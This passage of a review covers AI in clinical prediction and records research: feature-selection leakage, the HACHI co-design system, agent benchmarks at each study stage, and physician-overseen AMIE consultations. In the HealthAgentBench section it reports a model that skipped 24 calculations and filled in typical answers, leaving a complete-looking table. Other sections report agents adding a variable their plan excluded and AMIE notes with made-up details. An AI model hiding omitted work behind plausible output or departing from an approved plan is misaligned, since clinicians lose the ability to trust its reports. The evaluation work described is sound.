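The same calculation gives lupus 10 points. Together, the two features account for the 35-point rise from 10% to 45%. With more features, the method averages over every order in which they could be added, or estimates that average.

This helps a surgeon find strange behaviour in a model. If the hospital's ward code contributed more to the predictions than the steroid dose, the surgeon would have good reason to question the data. But Shapley values describe how a model uses its features, and a feature can improve predictions without having any effect on the disease. People with severe lupus also tend to receive higher doses. If the illness damaged bone and the records did not show how severe it was, the model would attribute some of that damage to the dose.

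Osteonecrosis data contain a link that could mislead in this way. Qi and colleagues analysed reports of suspected drug side effects sent to the FDA. The odds that a report concerned osteonecrosis were about 158 times as high for tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral, as for other drugs. Among reports from health professionals, the ratio was about 6. The drug had been the subject of lawsuits over bone and kidney damage, and lawyers had sent 84.5% of its osteonecrosis reports. A model trained on all the reports would probably give the drug a large Shapley value, although much of its link to osteonecrosis came from how the reports reached the database.

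The physicians at Zhongshan Hospital hoped that interpreting the model would improve their understanding of risk factors. Interpretation can suggest factors to investigate, but a surgeon should not lower a patient's dose just because it has a high Shapley value. To learn whether a lower dose prevents osteonecrosis, researchers would need a trial, or a study that convincingly accounts for why some patients receive more.

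The two phases can also produce a false sense of confirmation. Physicians choose the features they believe matter, and the AI then ranks only those features. A high rank may therefore be mistaken for independent support for the physicians' choices.

### Feedback from experts, but no accuracy figures

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated the system by interviewing experts. The experts liked being able to explore drug side effects, update the features and put their own knowledge into the model. They said the analysis was more thorough than with their previous methods, and that they intended to use the approach in future research. They also worried that poor data would make the AI produce wrong results and that people would rely on it too much.

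These findings are useful evidence about whether physicians would accept this way of working, and the requirements give other hospitals a sensible starting point. The paper does not show that the finished model predicts osteonecrosis well, because it reports no sensitivity, specificity or other accuracy figure, although the system's log displays performance for each round. It also does not compare this division of work with another. For example, the AI could have proposed the features and physicians could have removed the bad ones, which might have produced an equally good model with less effort from the physicians.

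The researchers acknowledge that bias in hospital records could limit how well the results apply elsewhere, and that the system needs testing with more users from outside the project. Experts who help design a tool may judge it less harshly than colleagues who first see it when they are busy.

### How choosing features on test patients inflates a score

To estimate how a model will do on new patients, a team trains it on some patients and tests it on others. The test is fair only if the test patients had no part in building the model. Ouyang and colleagues mention a test set but do not say whether the physicians chose their features without seeing those patients. Physicians can see who has osteonecrosis in the first phase, so a surgeon who explored the whole cohort would have seen which test patients had it.

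If a team has 40 patients, half of them with osteonecrosis, and 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each that are no better than coin tosses, about eight of those facts will match the diagnosis in at least 28 patients by luck. Suppose a surgeon looks through all 40 records, notices a fact that matches in 28, and adds it to the feature list. The team then randomly splits the patients into 20 for training and 20 for testing. On average, the fact will match the diagnosis in 14 of the 20 test patients, or 70%, but it would match in only 50% of new patients. If the surgeon had seen only the training patients, the chosen fact would have matched in about 10 of the 20 test patients, and the team would have seen that it was useless.

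The documentation for scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, shows the same effect with 200 cases and 10,000 random features. Choosing the best 25 features using all the data gives an accuracy of 76%, while choosing them using only the training data gives 50%, the accuracy expected from random features.

Real medical data can be just as misleading. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) used blood samples from 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each person. They scored models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When they used everyone's data to pick the 50 measurements most strongly linked to the diagnosis, the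 AUC was 0.998, but it fell to 0.711 when they used only the training data to pick them.

Choosing measurements by how much they varied, without using the diagnoses, did not inflate the score. This fits the explanation that the leak comes from seeing the outcomes, but it is limited reassurance because those models were no better than chance either way.

Surgeons choose a few features, partly from medical knowledge they had before the study, instead of searching thousands blindly. The inflation in the osteonecrosis project would therefore probably be smaller than in these examples, but nobody can tell how much smaller without a clean test.

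The same mistake can also happen in later rounds. The system shows physicians the test patients' features and Shapley values, and the physicians then revise the model. The test set therefore influences the next version, even if nobody had seen those patients before. After five rounds, choosing the version with the best test score means choosing partly by luck.

Software can avoid this by repeating the whole feature selection separately inside each training set, but a surgeon cannot forget the patients they saw in the last set. For a physician-led phase, the simplest protection is to set some patients' records aside before anyone starts exploring, and test the final model on them once. Patients admitted after the exploration ends could be used instead, and would also show whether the model still works as practice changes. All of one patient's admissions must stay on the same side of the split.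 In voice recordings from 32 people, Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that the AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.693 when they stopped the same person's recordings from appearing in both training and test data.

Holding back some patients' records for testing leaves the surgeons fewer cases to learn from, which is a problem when a disease is uncommon. It also requires combining two research habits that can conflict. *Grand Challenge* (2025) describes the tension between visual analytics, in which people explore data to find ideas, and health research, in which they often register a hypothesis before looking at the data. It calls for workflows that combine them. The osteonecrosis team could explore freely in one group of patients, write down the final features and model, and then test them in the group held back.

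### Letting the AI propose features and clinicians object

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system from the University of California, San Francisco, that reverses the order of the osteonecrosis project. An AI first reads clinical notes, proposes yes-or-no questions about the patient, and builds a simple model from the answers. Clinicians and data scientists then review the questions, the AI's answers for individual patients, and the model's wrong predictions. They change the instructions or the data, and the AI starts another round.

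One team used it to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, and another used it to predict which adults would develop kidney injury after surgery. The team took about one to two hours to review each round.

| Model and round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain injury, 1 | 0.92 | "Brain bleed" predicted injury, but doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan | Removed children who already had scan results |
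| Brain injury, 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score seemed to raise the risk | Rejected features whose effect ran against clinical expectation |
| Brain injury, 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | Gave the campuses equal weight |
| Brain injury, 4 | 0.91 | The weaker campus had improved to 0.80 | Stopped |
| Kidney injury, 1 | 0.60 | The AI had ignored the type of surgery | Told it to consider surgical risks |
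| Kidney injury, 2 | 0.70 | Clinicians might answer vague questions differently | Asked for precise definitions, and for medication features |
| Kidney injury, 3 | 0.73 | The questions were now clear enough to use | Stopped |

The "brain bleed" feature shows what a clinician can add at this stage. Many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes, so the model was partly predicting something that doctors already knew. Removing those children lowered the AUC but made the model more useful, and an automatic process that chose the highest-scoring version would have kept them in the data.

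Sivaraman and colleagues, whose team includes some of HACHI's developers, think the problem might have surfaced earlier if everyone could have seen when each note was written. They also note that clinicians could change HACHI's general instructions but could not directly edit a feature's wording.

HACHI's evaluation is much stronger than the osteonecrosis project's, but it shares one weakness. Reviewers saw each model's performance on held-out patients before deciding what to change, so the final scores for those patients may be too high. Only the kidney model was also tested on patients from a later period. Its AUC on those patients rose from 0.61 in the first round to 0.77 in the second, then fell to 0.76 in the third. The clinicians' advice to include surgical risks clearly helped. Feng and colleagues credit the third round's precise definitions with improving accuracy, but the results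 from the later patients don't support that. Clearer questions may still be easier to use on a ward.

The researchers also compared HACHI with a fixed list of features. For brain injury, the list reached an AUC of 0.88 and HACHI reached 0.91. The researchers simulated a clinician's list by combining features that earlier researchers had considered with suggestions from a medical AI tool, so the comparison does not show how a surgeon's own list would have performed.

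A prostate cancer study did use features chosen by real clinicians. Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, tried to predict which of 147 patients would have a recurrence within five years. Oncologists and data scientists spent about a year defining features and extracting them, many by hand. They read only notes from before treatment, so they did not know whose cancer had returned. This guards against the leak described above, but it would not suit the osteonecrosis project's first phase, which depends on comparing patients whose outcomes are known.

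The clinicians' features gave an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for basic data such as age and laboratory results. SNOW, a group of AI agents that chose and extracted features without clinicians, reached 0.76. When an AI extracted the clinicians' features by following their written instructions, the AUC was 0.73.

Only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, so each test group contained three or four recurrences. Wang and colleagues repeated the split 50 times, which makes the result depend less on any one split but adds no patients. The study therefore cannot establish that SNOW's features are as good as the oncologists', but it makes a year of manual work harder to justify if the only goal is prediction.

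A sensible alternative for the osteonecrosis team to test would be letting the AI propose most of the features from the records. The surgeons could then spend their time on questions that are hard to answer from the records: when a doctor first suspected the disease, which patients never had a scan, and what kind of risk the AI has missed.

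## Which parts of a clinical data study AI agents can carry out

An AI agent here is a language model that can write analysis code, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. A research team can give an agent a database and a question and get back a finished report, so in principle the team could hand over every stage of a records study. But agents perform much better at some stages than at others.

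### A baseline from 2025

In *MedAgentBoard*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) compared a single language model with three multi-agent systems on 100 analysis questions. The single model wrote code from a description of the data, while the agents in each multi-agent system worked together and ran code. Fifty questions used MIMIC-IV, a large, widely used research collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and fifty used a dataset of COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China. The underlying model was the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

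Adding the two hospitals together gives 25 questions of each type. These are the numbers that each system answered fully correctly:

| Type of question (25 each) | Single model | SmolAgents | OpenManus | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data and simple statistics | 19 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Building a predictive model | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Drawing a chart | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Writing a report | 1 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

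Three doctoral students in computer science graded the answers, so the grades measure whether the code completed the task more than whether a doctor would trust the result. Many failures were obvious. In 10 of its 25 modelling tasks, for example, the single model never saved the model it was supposed to build. Others were easier to miss, such as the anomalous numbers in seven of OpenManus's charts, compared with six charts it got right.

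DeepSeek-V3 is now old, and newer models do much better at some of these stages.

### Framing the question and planning the analysis

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a published study of injections for an eye disease that destroys central vision. The study covered 7,802 eyes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and its researchers had released their data and code, so the testers had reference answers. The agent proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote and carried out an analysis plan in another nine, and carried out a plan that the researchers supplied in the last nine.

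Two graders scored the agent's 18 questions at 4.2 out of 5 for importance but only 3.0 for novelty. A third of the questions were about whether patients had completed their first course of injections. Some of the more original ones, such as what explains ethnic differences in vision, needed information that the dataset barely contained. An agent can therefore give a clinician a useful list of questions, but someone who knows the literature and the data still has to choose among them.

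All nine plans proposed suitable methods, namely Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate how many patients have reached an outcome by each point in time, and Cox models, which estimate how a patient's features change the rate at which they reach it. But the two best plans led to the worst analyses. One script crashed, and the other included a variable that its plan had ruled out. The least detailed plan led to a correct set of patients. Nine plans are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the code needs checking even when the plan has been approved.

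### Extracting the data and finding errors in them

In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one attempt at each of 75 healthcare tasks. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results are a much better guide to current ability than those from 2025. Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks that involved answering specific questions from patient records, getting all 51 questions right.

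An older model, Opus 5, answered 48 of the 51 questions correctly when they were split into five tasks, but only 27 when they came in one. In the combined task, it skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from its training examples instead. The table had no gaps, so a reader could not have told from the table alone that nearly half the work was missing.

Agents did worse at finding errors that nobody had described to them. The researchers hid faults such as impossible vital signs and conflicting demographic details in eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total. An agent passed a task only if it found all the required groups of errors. Opus 5.5 did best, passing four of the eight tasks. Staff who know the hospital can help. A nurse might remember that one ward recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit until 2015, and the agent can then search for every affected record.

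### Preparing the patients and variables

Hospital databases rarely have a column for "sepsis" or "kidney injury". Researchers derive these conditions from laboratory results, drug orders and timestamps, and small choices in how they do so affect which patients are counted as having the condition. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 such derivations.

GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 matched about 70% of the reference values on average, and 84% with instructions that clinicians had reviewed. But only 25 of the 280 runs with instructions passed every check, compared with 13 of 280 without. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, with 37 and 25 full passes. Most of the failed GPT runs had the right rows but too many wrong values.

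Most of the improvement came from giving complete rules. On eight of the tasks, a plain written definition raised the match rate from 61% to 77%. More detailed instructions, which also explained where to find things in the database, raised it to 79%, but that further gain could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, instructions for the wrong task did not help. A clinician may therefore improve the result more by writing down exactly what counts as kidney injury than by waiting to review the output.

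In *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026), the agent defines the index date (the day from which follow-up counts), the inclusion and exclusion criteria, the period of records to use, and the outcome before extracting any patient data. The osteonecrosis team would need to define the same four things.

These pass rates measure agreement with public research code, which clinicians criticised. The reference code for SOFA, a score of organ failure, gives an organ zero points if its data are missing, as though it were healthy. An agent that matched this code perfectly could therefore understate how ill some patients were.

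### Running the statistics

In the eye study, seven of the nine runs that wrote their own plans analysed 5,794 eyes instead of the correct 5,978. Their code used a strict inequality, such as "more than" instead of "at least", which excluded the 184 eyes exactly on the boundary. Independent runs usually made the same mistake, so repeating the analysis was unlikely to reveal it. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs got the right number.

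The missing 3% barely affected the Kaplan–Meier results. The estimated median time to reach good vision was about two years in every completed run.

The Cox models were less dependable. The supplied plan excluded the number of injections from the model and included the reason, but the agent added it anyway. In the reference analysis, every five additional letters a patient could read on the eye chart at the start multiplied the rate of reaching good vision by 1.43. Four of the eight completed runs produced estimates between 1.22 and 1.26, and the other four were close to 1.43. The programs' output contained no warning of a problem.

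None of the original runs tested whether the Cox model's assumptions held. When the researchers later told the agent to run such checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. A statistician can therefore improve an agent's work by asking for specific checks. The reference analysis itself violated an assumption and did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, so an agent could reproduce its numbers without producing a sound analysis.

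### Building a predictive model

Modelling was among AI agents' weakest stages in 2025 and is now one of their strongest. Liu and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks that involved predicting medical events or cancer survival. To pass, an agent's model had to at least match standard models designed by human engineers on medical events, and beat them on survival. Every agent passed at least seven tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed all 11. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the tasks differ, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

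Modelling may suit agents because they can measure their progress. An agent can try several models, score each on data from patients kept out of training, and keep the best. It has no such score when deciding which patients count as infected. A model can also score well without being useful, as the "brain bleed" feature in the head-injury model showed.

Having an agent build a model is also better than asking a language model for the prediction. Zhu and colleagues compared both approaches at predicting deaths in hospital, using 200 patients from MIMIC-IV. AdaCare, a neural network trained on hospital records, reached an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which read each patient's data as text, reached 0.86 and 0.77. Newer language models might narrow the gap, but a small trained model also costs less to run and is easier to test.

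### Charts and reports

None of the 2026 benchmarks described here grades charts as a separate stage, so the main evidence for that stage is still the 2025 result of four to seven correct out of 25. That result probably understates what current agents can do.

Wu and colleagues found that the agent usually copied numbers accurately from its own output into its reports. A clinician judged eight of its 17 narrative summaries fully satisfactory. Seven had a minor problem, and two had errors that could mislead a doctor. In one of those two, the agent wrote that a drug worked better than its rival at restoring good vision, although the original study had found no difference.

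The other reported that patients who started with better vision lost good vision sooner, and gave a confident explanation. The mistake came from the analysis, in which the agent had switched from the programming language R to Python and split the follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This also raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867, so a reader looking only at that figure would have thought this analysis was the best.

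*ProCARE* (2026) describes a system that includes a claim in a report only if readers can trace the evidence for it. In tests that included 36 study tasks on liver cancer, the system's claims were easier to trace than those of other agents. This requirement should help prevent invented findings, such as the drug's supposed advantage. It would help less with the reversed result, which the agent could have traced to a real but faulty calculation.

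### Whole studies

Errors build up when an agent carries out every stage. If each of five stages had a 90% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the whole study would be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

*Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the methods of 162 published studies that used MIMIC-IV data and asked them to produce the results. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 39.9% of the studies. To succeed on a study, it had to answer every multiple-choice question about the findings correctly and match every main result on statistical significance and, for effects, on direction. It answered 71% of all the multiple-choice questions correctly, so many of its failed studies were partly correct.

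The software around the model also affected the results. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 31% of the studies in one agent program and 1% in another, where it often stopped after the first answer to ask whether it should continue. A hospital should test the complete system it plans to use. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Research outside medicine suggests why a mismatch with published results is not always an error. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared agents with social scientists who had analysed the same data, and found that the agents' estimates mostly stayed close to the range of the human ones. The agents in that study reproduced a published study's exact estimates only when they had its code. But in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), also on social science, the strongest agents exactly matched more than 40% of the coefficients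 they produced without the original code. Descriptive statistics were easier for them than the main results.

### How a cohort definition changes a death rate

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patients with suspected infection die there. Its database does not record suspicion, so researchers infer it from treatment. Under Ill and colleagues' definition, a patient counts if they started antibiotics and staff took a culture (a sample tested for microbes) up to 72 hours before or 24 hours after the first dose. The figures in this example are invented.

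In this hospital, 2,000 patients had antibiotics and a diagnostic culture within those limits, and 300 of them died. Another 1,000 had antibiotics to prevent infection during surgery and a routine screening swab, and 20 of them died. An agent that counts every culture will combine the two groups.

It might also swap the time limits, accepting cultures up to 24 hours before the antibiotics or 72 hours after. The swap would drop 400 patients whose doctors had waited for a result before treating them, 20 of whom died. It would also add 200 patients who had a culture taken only when they got worse on antibiotics, 60 of whom died.

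Finally, the agent might count rows as patients when its table has one row per antibiotic order. If each patient who died had four orders and each survivor had two, the 2,000 patients would fill 4,600 rows, 1,200 of them for patients who died.

| What the agent counts | Deaths | Total | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a diagnostic culture | 300 | 2,000 | 15.0% |
| Patients with any culture | 320 | 3,000 | 10.7% |
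| Diagnostic cultures, time limits swapped | 340 | 1,800 | 18.9% |
| Antibiotic orders instead of patients | 1,200 | 4,600 | 26.1% |

The first two rates measure different things, and a clinician has to decide which one the study is about. The clinicians who reviewed the real definition warned that including too many kinds of culture can overstate the number of patients with a suspected infection. The last two rates are wrong, but both would be believable in a hospital with very sick patients. A clinician could catch the swapped limits by reading the records of a few patients near each limit. Comparing the number of rows with the number of patients would reveal the last mistake in seconds.

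### Common errors and who can catch them

Some checks need knowledge of patients and others need someone who can read the code. For most errors it is worth doing both.

| Error | How it shows | Check for a clinician | Check for a statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cohort definition | The total is slightly off, or the patients are unusually well or ill | Read 20 records, including patients just inside and outside each limit | Check every inequality and count the patients left after each step |
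| Missing values treated as normal | Very ill patients have healthy scores | Ask why doctors did not order the test | Repeat the analysis with other ways of handling missing values |
| Guesses in place of calculations | One answer appears unusually often | Work out five answers by hand from the records | Confirm that code produced every value |
| Wrong variable in the model | An estimate shifts without any warning | Compare the list of variables with the plan | Read the model formula line by line |
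| Plausible chart of the wrong variable | The shape looks right, but the range or units do not | Find three known patients on the chart | Redraw it from the source table |
| Wrong unit for an effect | An important factor seems to have little effect | Ask what a one-unit change means for a patient | Convert the result to the usual unit |
| Reversed result | The report explains a surprising finding with confidence | Ask whether it makes medical sense | Check how the code defines the outcome and splits follow-up |

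In the eye study, several runs reported the effect of starting vision on the rate of recovery per letter on the chart instead of per five letters. Each letter multiplied the rate by only 1.075, but five letters multiply it by 1.075⁵, or about 1.44, almost the same as in the reference analysis. The calculation was right, but a busy doctor might have seen 1.075 and dismissed the effect as trivial.

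AI can do some of the checking. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether individual patients belonged in ten study cohorts. On average, it accepted 93% of eligible patients and rejected 91% of ineligible ones. The researchers had created many of the ineligible patients by altering real records. In an asthma cohort, though, GPT-5 rejected almost half the eligible patients. The method also checks only patients whom an agent has included, so it cannot find those wrongly left out, such as the patients whose 184 eyes were omitted.

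Nobody yet knows how much time a team saves once this checking is included. Wu and colleagues argue that reading the code line by line cancels much of the time saved, but they did not measure how long it takes. None of the studies described here compares physicians and statisticians working with an agent against a similar team without one. Experienced data scientists will probably save the most time, because a beginner may take longer to check the code than to get help writing it.

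### Who is better placed at each stage

| Stage | Better-placed party | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Clinician, choosing from the AI's suggestions | Weak: 18 questions about one dataset |
| Planning the analysis | AI drafts, statistician approves | Weak: nine plans for one study |
| Extracting specified data | AI, with spot checks | Moderate: good results in 2025 and 2026, but few tasks |
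| Finding errors in the data | Both together | Weak: eight tasks, and no test of people and AI together |
| Defining patients and variables | Clinician writes the rules, AI codes them | Moderate: 28 tasks and four models, but imperfect reference answers |
| Running the statistics | AI, with a statistician checking the formula and assumptions | Moderate that errors occur; weak on how often current models make them |
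| Building a predictive model | AI, with a clinician checking the features | Moderate: 11 tasks and six recent agents, but no test in patient care |
| Drawing charts | AI drafts, clinician checks against known patients | Weak: 25 tasks with an old model |
| Reporting the findings | Clinician, working from the AI's draft | Weak: 17 summaries of one study |

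## AI takes the history and drafts the plan, a physician authorises it

Unlike an AI agent analysing old hospital records, an AI that interviews a patient can affect that patient while it works, because the patient wants to know what is wrong and may act on the answer. One way to limit the danger is to have the AI take the history and draft a diagnosis and plan, but withhold the draft from the patient until a physician has approved it.

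Google designed such a system around AMIE, the chatbot that outscored primary care physicians in simulated consultations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, called guardrailed AMIE. The AI interviews the patient and drafts the plan, then a primary care physician makes the decision.

### How guardrailed AMIE handles a patient

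Suppose a 50-year-old woman types that she has had pain under her right ribs for two weeks. AMIE interviews her in three phases:

1. Intake. AMIE asks about the pain, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply it updates a summary of what it has learned. It moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
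2. Testing the possible diagnoses. If the list includes gallstones and a stomach ulcer, AMIE asks questions that help tell them apart, such as whether the pain follows fatty meals or whether she takes anti-inflammatory painkillers. It revises the list as she answers.
3. Closing summary. AMIE tells her what it has understood, asks her to correct it, and invites questions. It then explains that a physician will see the transcript.

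A second AI agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation (such as a test, drug or referral) tailored to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The interviewing agent already has instructions not to give advice, but a worried patient may press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. When an actor in the trial asked whether the symptoms could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it could not discuss specific possibilities yet.

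Another agent then writes a note in a format that doctors already use, known as SOAP:

- Subjective: what the patient reports.
- Objective: measurements, examination findings and test results.
- Assessment: the possible diagnoses and the reasons for them.
- Plan: tests, treatment and follow-up.

The agent writes the note's two factual sections first, then the two that require medical reasoning, and finally a draft message to the patient. The physician sees the transcript, note and message side by side and can edit the note and message. The physician then either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient directly.

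### Why the review can happen later

Licensed professionals are accountable for individual diagnoses and treatment plans, so Vedadi and colleagues had a physician step in after the interview and before any advice was given. Some other medical chatbots rely on live supervision. For example, a general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan, within 15 minutes. Such a service can handle only as many conversations as its doctors have time to follow.

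During the conversation, guardrailed AMIE gives the patient no advice that a physician might need to correct. So the woman with the pain could answer its questions on Sunday night, and a physician could review her case on Monday morning, along with several others.

A delay is acceptable only if the problem can wait. If the woman had crushing chest pain, someone should tell her to call an ambulance immediately, but that could count as individualised advice under the system's definition. A clinic would need an exception for emergencies, or a way to pass them to a person at once. In the trial, physicians reviewing the drafts often added an escalation to more urgent care, whether AMIE or a clinician had written them.

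### The trial with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases. Actors played the patient in each case three times by text: once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat many conditions without being doctors, often under a physician's supervision.

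The 20 physicians and the 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants followed the same rules as AMIE. They took a history without giving individual advice, then wrote a note and a draft message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the drafts without knowing who had produced them. Independent physicians then rated the results.

| Share of cases, unless stated otherwise | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
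|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Average share of listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as scored by an AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
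| Raters judged the final decision appropriate | 50.0% | 28.3% | 40.0% |

Raters found no definite cases of individual advice in AMIE's interviews. They marked 10% of the interviews as doubtful, for example where AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log. Only one rater judged each interview, and raters in earlier work had often disagreed about what counts as advice.

The last row is the least encouraging because, even when AMIE did the interview, raters thought the final decision was appropriate in only half the cases. In 43.3%, they thought the reviewing physician had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other 6.7%, they thought there was too little information to send one.

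The comparison was unfair to the clinicians. Google's researchers acknowledge in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) that the workflow "would likely significantly underestimate clinicians' capabilities". The clinicians had no training in this way of working. Physicians learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions and usually tell the patient what they think, but here they had to keep that to themselves and question the patient by text. The trial therefore shows that AMIE was better at a job designed for it, not that it takes a better history than a doctor in an ordinary appointment. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the trial and employed all its authors.

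### How much time the review saves

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. This comparison across studies is approximate, and it leaves out cases in which the reviewing physician decides to contact the patient.

For example, suppose a full consultation takes 20 minutes, so a review takes 12. In the trial, physicians declined to send AMIE's message in 4 of the 60 cases. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation:

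Average physician time = 12 + (4 ÷ 60) × 20 ≈ 13.3 minutes

The saving falls from 40% to about 33%. A real clinic might have to call more patients, because their cases are less clear-cut than scripted ones.

AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review. In interviews, the reviewing physicians described the work as mentally demanding. If a clinic filled the time saved with more reviews, physicians might therefore tire and check less carefully. The trial did not test a full day of reviewing.

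### What the physicians' edits changed

Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant edit. But their edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%. Their edits improved the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' lists in 16.7% of cases and the early-career physicians' lists in 20%. In AMIE's plans, edits tended to weaken the choice of tests but improve the follow-up advice.

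One explanation is that AMIE's drafts started with higher ratings, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. The reviewing physicians and the raters may also have wanted different things from a note. For instance, reviewers often shortened AMIE's notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, which saves the next reader time but removes information that a rater might value.

Some useful edits would barely affect a rating of the diagnoses. The researchers' review of the edits found that physicians consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up. AMIE made such errors at a rate of 12.5%. Clinicians misremembered what a patient had told them at similar rates, 14.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for physicians. In one case AMIE missed that a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against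 an inflamed gallbladder.

The reviewers had no training in the task either, and some wanted more ways to contact the patient. Better preparation might make their edits more useful. In this trial, though, the physician's review made someone accountable for the decision but did not reliably improve the diagnosis. A hospital that adopts this arrangement should keep the original and edited drafts and compare them with what the patient turns out to have.

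### AMIE with real patients

AMIE has also interviewed patients at a primary care practice in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) asked 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency appointments to chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Their physicians received the transcript and a summary before the visit. The analysis covers the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

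The clinic study used a different version of AMIE and a different division of work.

| | Simulated trial | Clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Actors playing 60 invented cases | 100 real patients |
| What AMIE told them | No individual diagnosis or plan | Possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor |
| Physician oversight | Review after the conversation | A physician watched every conversation live |
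| How the patient got a decision | A message that a physician had approved | An ordinary appointment |
| Comparison group | Two groups of clinicians under the same rules | None |

The clinic study tested whether AMIE could interview real patients safely with a doctor watching, and whether the resulting transcript was useful. It therefore did not test delayed review.

The watching physicians had instructions to stop a conversation if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop, but they never stopped one. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors added to three conversations, once to check for symptoms of a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors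 corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

A hundred conversations are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of such conversations needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 5% chance that a sample of 100 included none of them (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study period, and 3% of those would be about 44.

The study also excluded many harder cases. Patients could not take part if they were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. They also needed a computer and English as their main language. Even so, two patients with a pregnancy or mental health concern started a conversation, because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. A clinic that relies on the booking reason to decide who can use a chatbot should expect similar cases.

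### How good the diagnoses and plans were

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians used the patient's chart to settle on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases, among the top three in 75%, and first in 56%. This is a good result given that AMIE could only interview patients, without access to their records or the ability to examine them.

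This accuracy figure may somewhat overstate AMIE's performance, because the physicians received AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses before they made their own. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. If a physician accepted AMIE's suggestion for a cough that then cleared up by itself, AMIE would appear from the chart to have been right. In the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high, and the difference could be due to chance.

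AMIE also wrote a plan for each patient, which the researchers kept from the patients and their physicians. Other physicians compared these plans with the ones in the charts, without knowing which was which. Their ratings of the two sets of plans did not differ significantly for safety or appropriateness, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference. They rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

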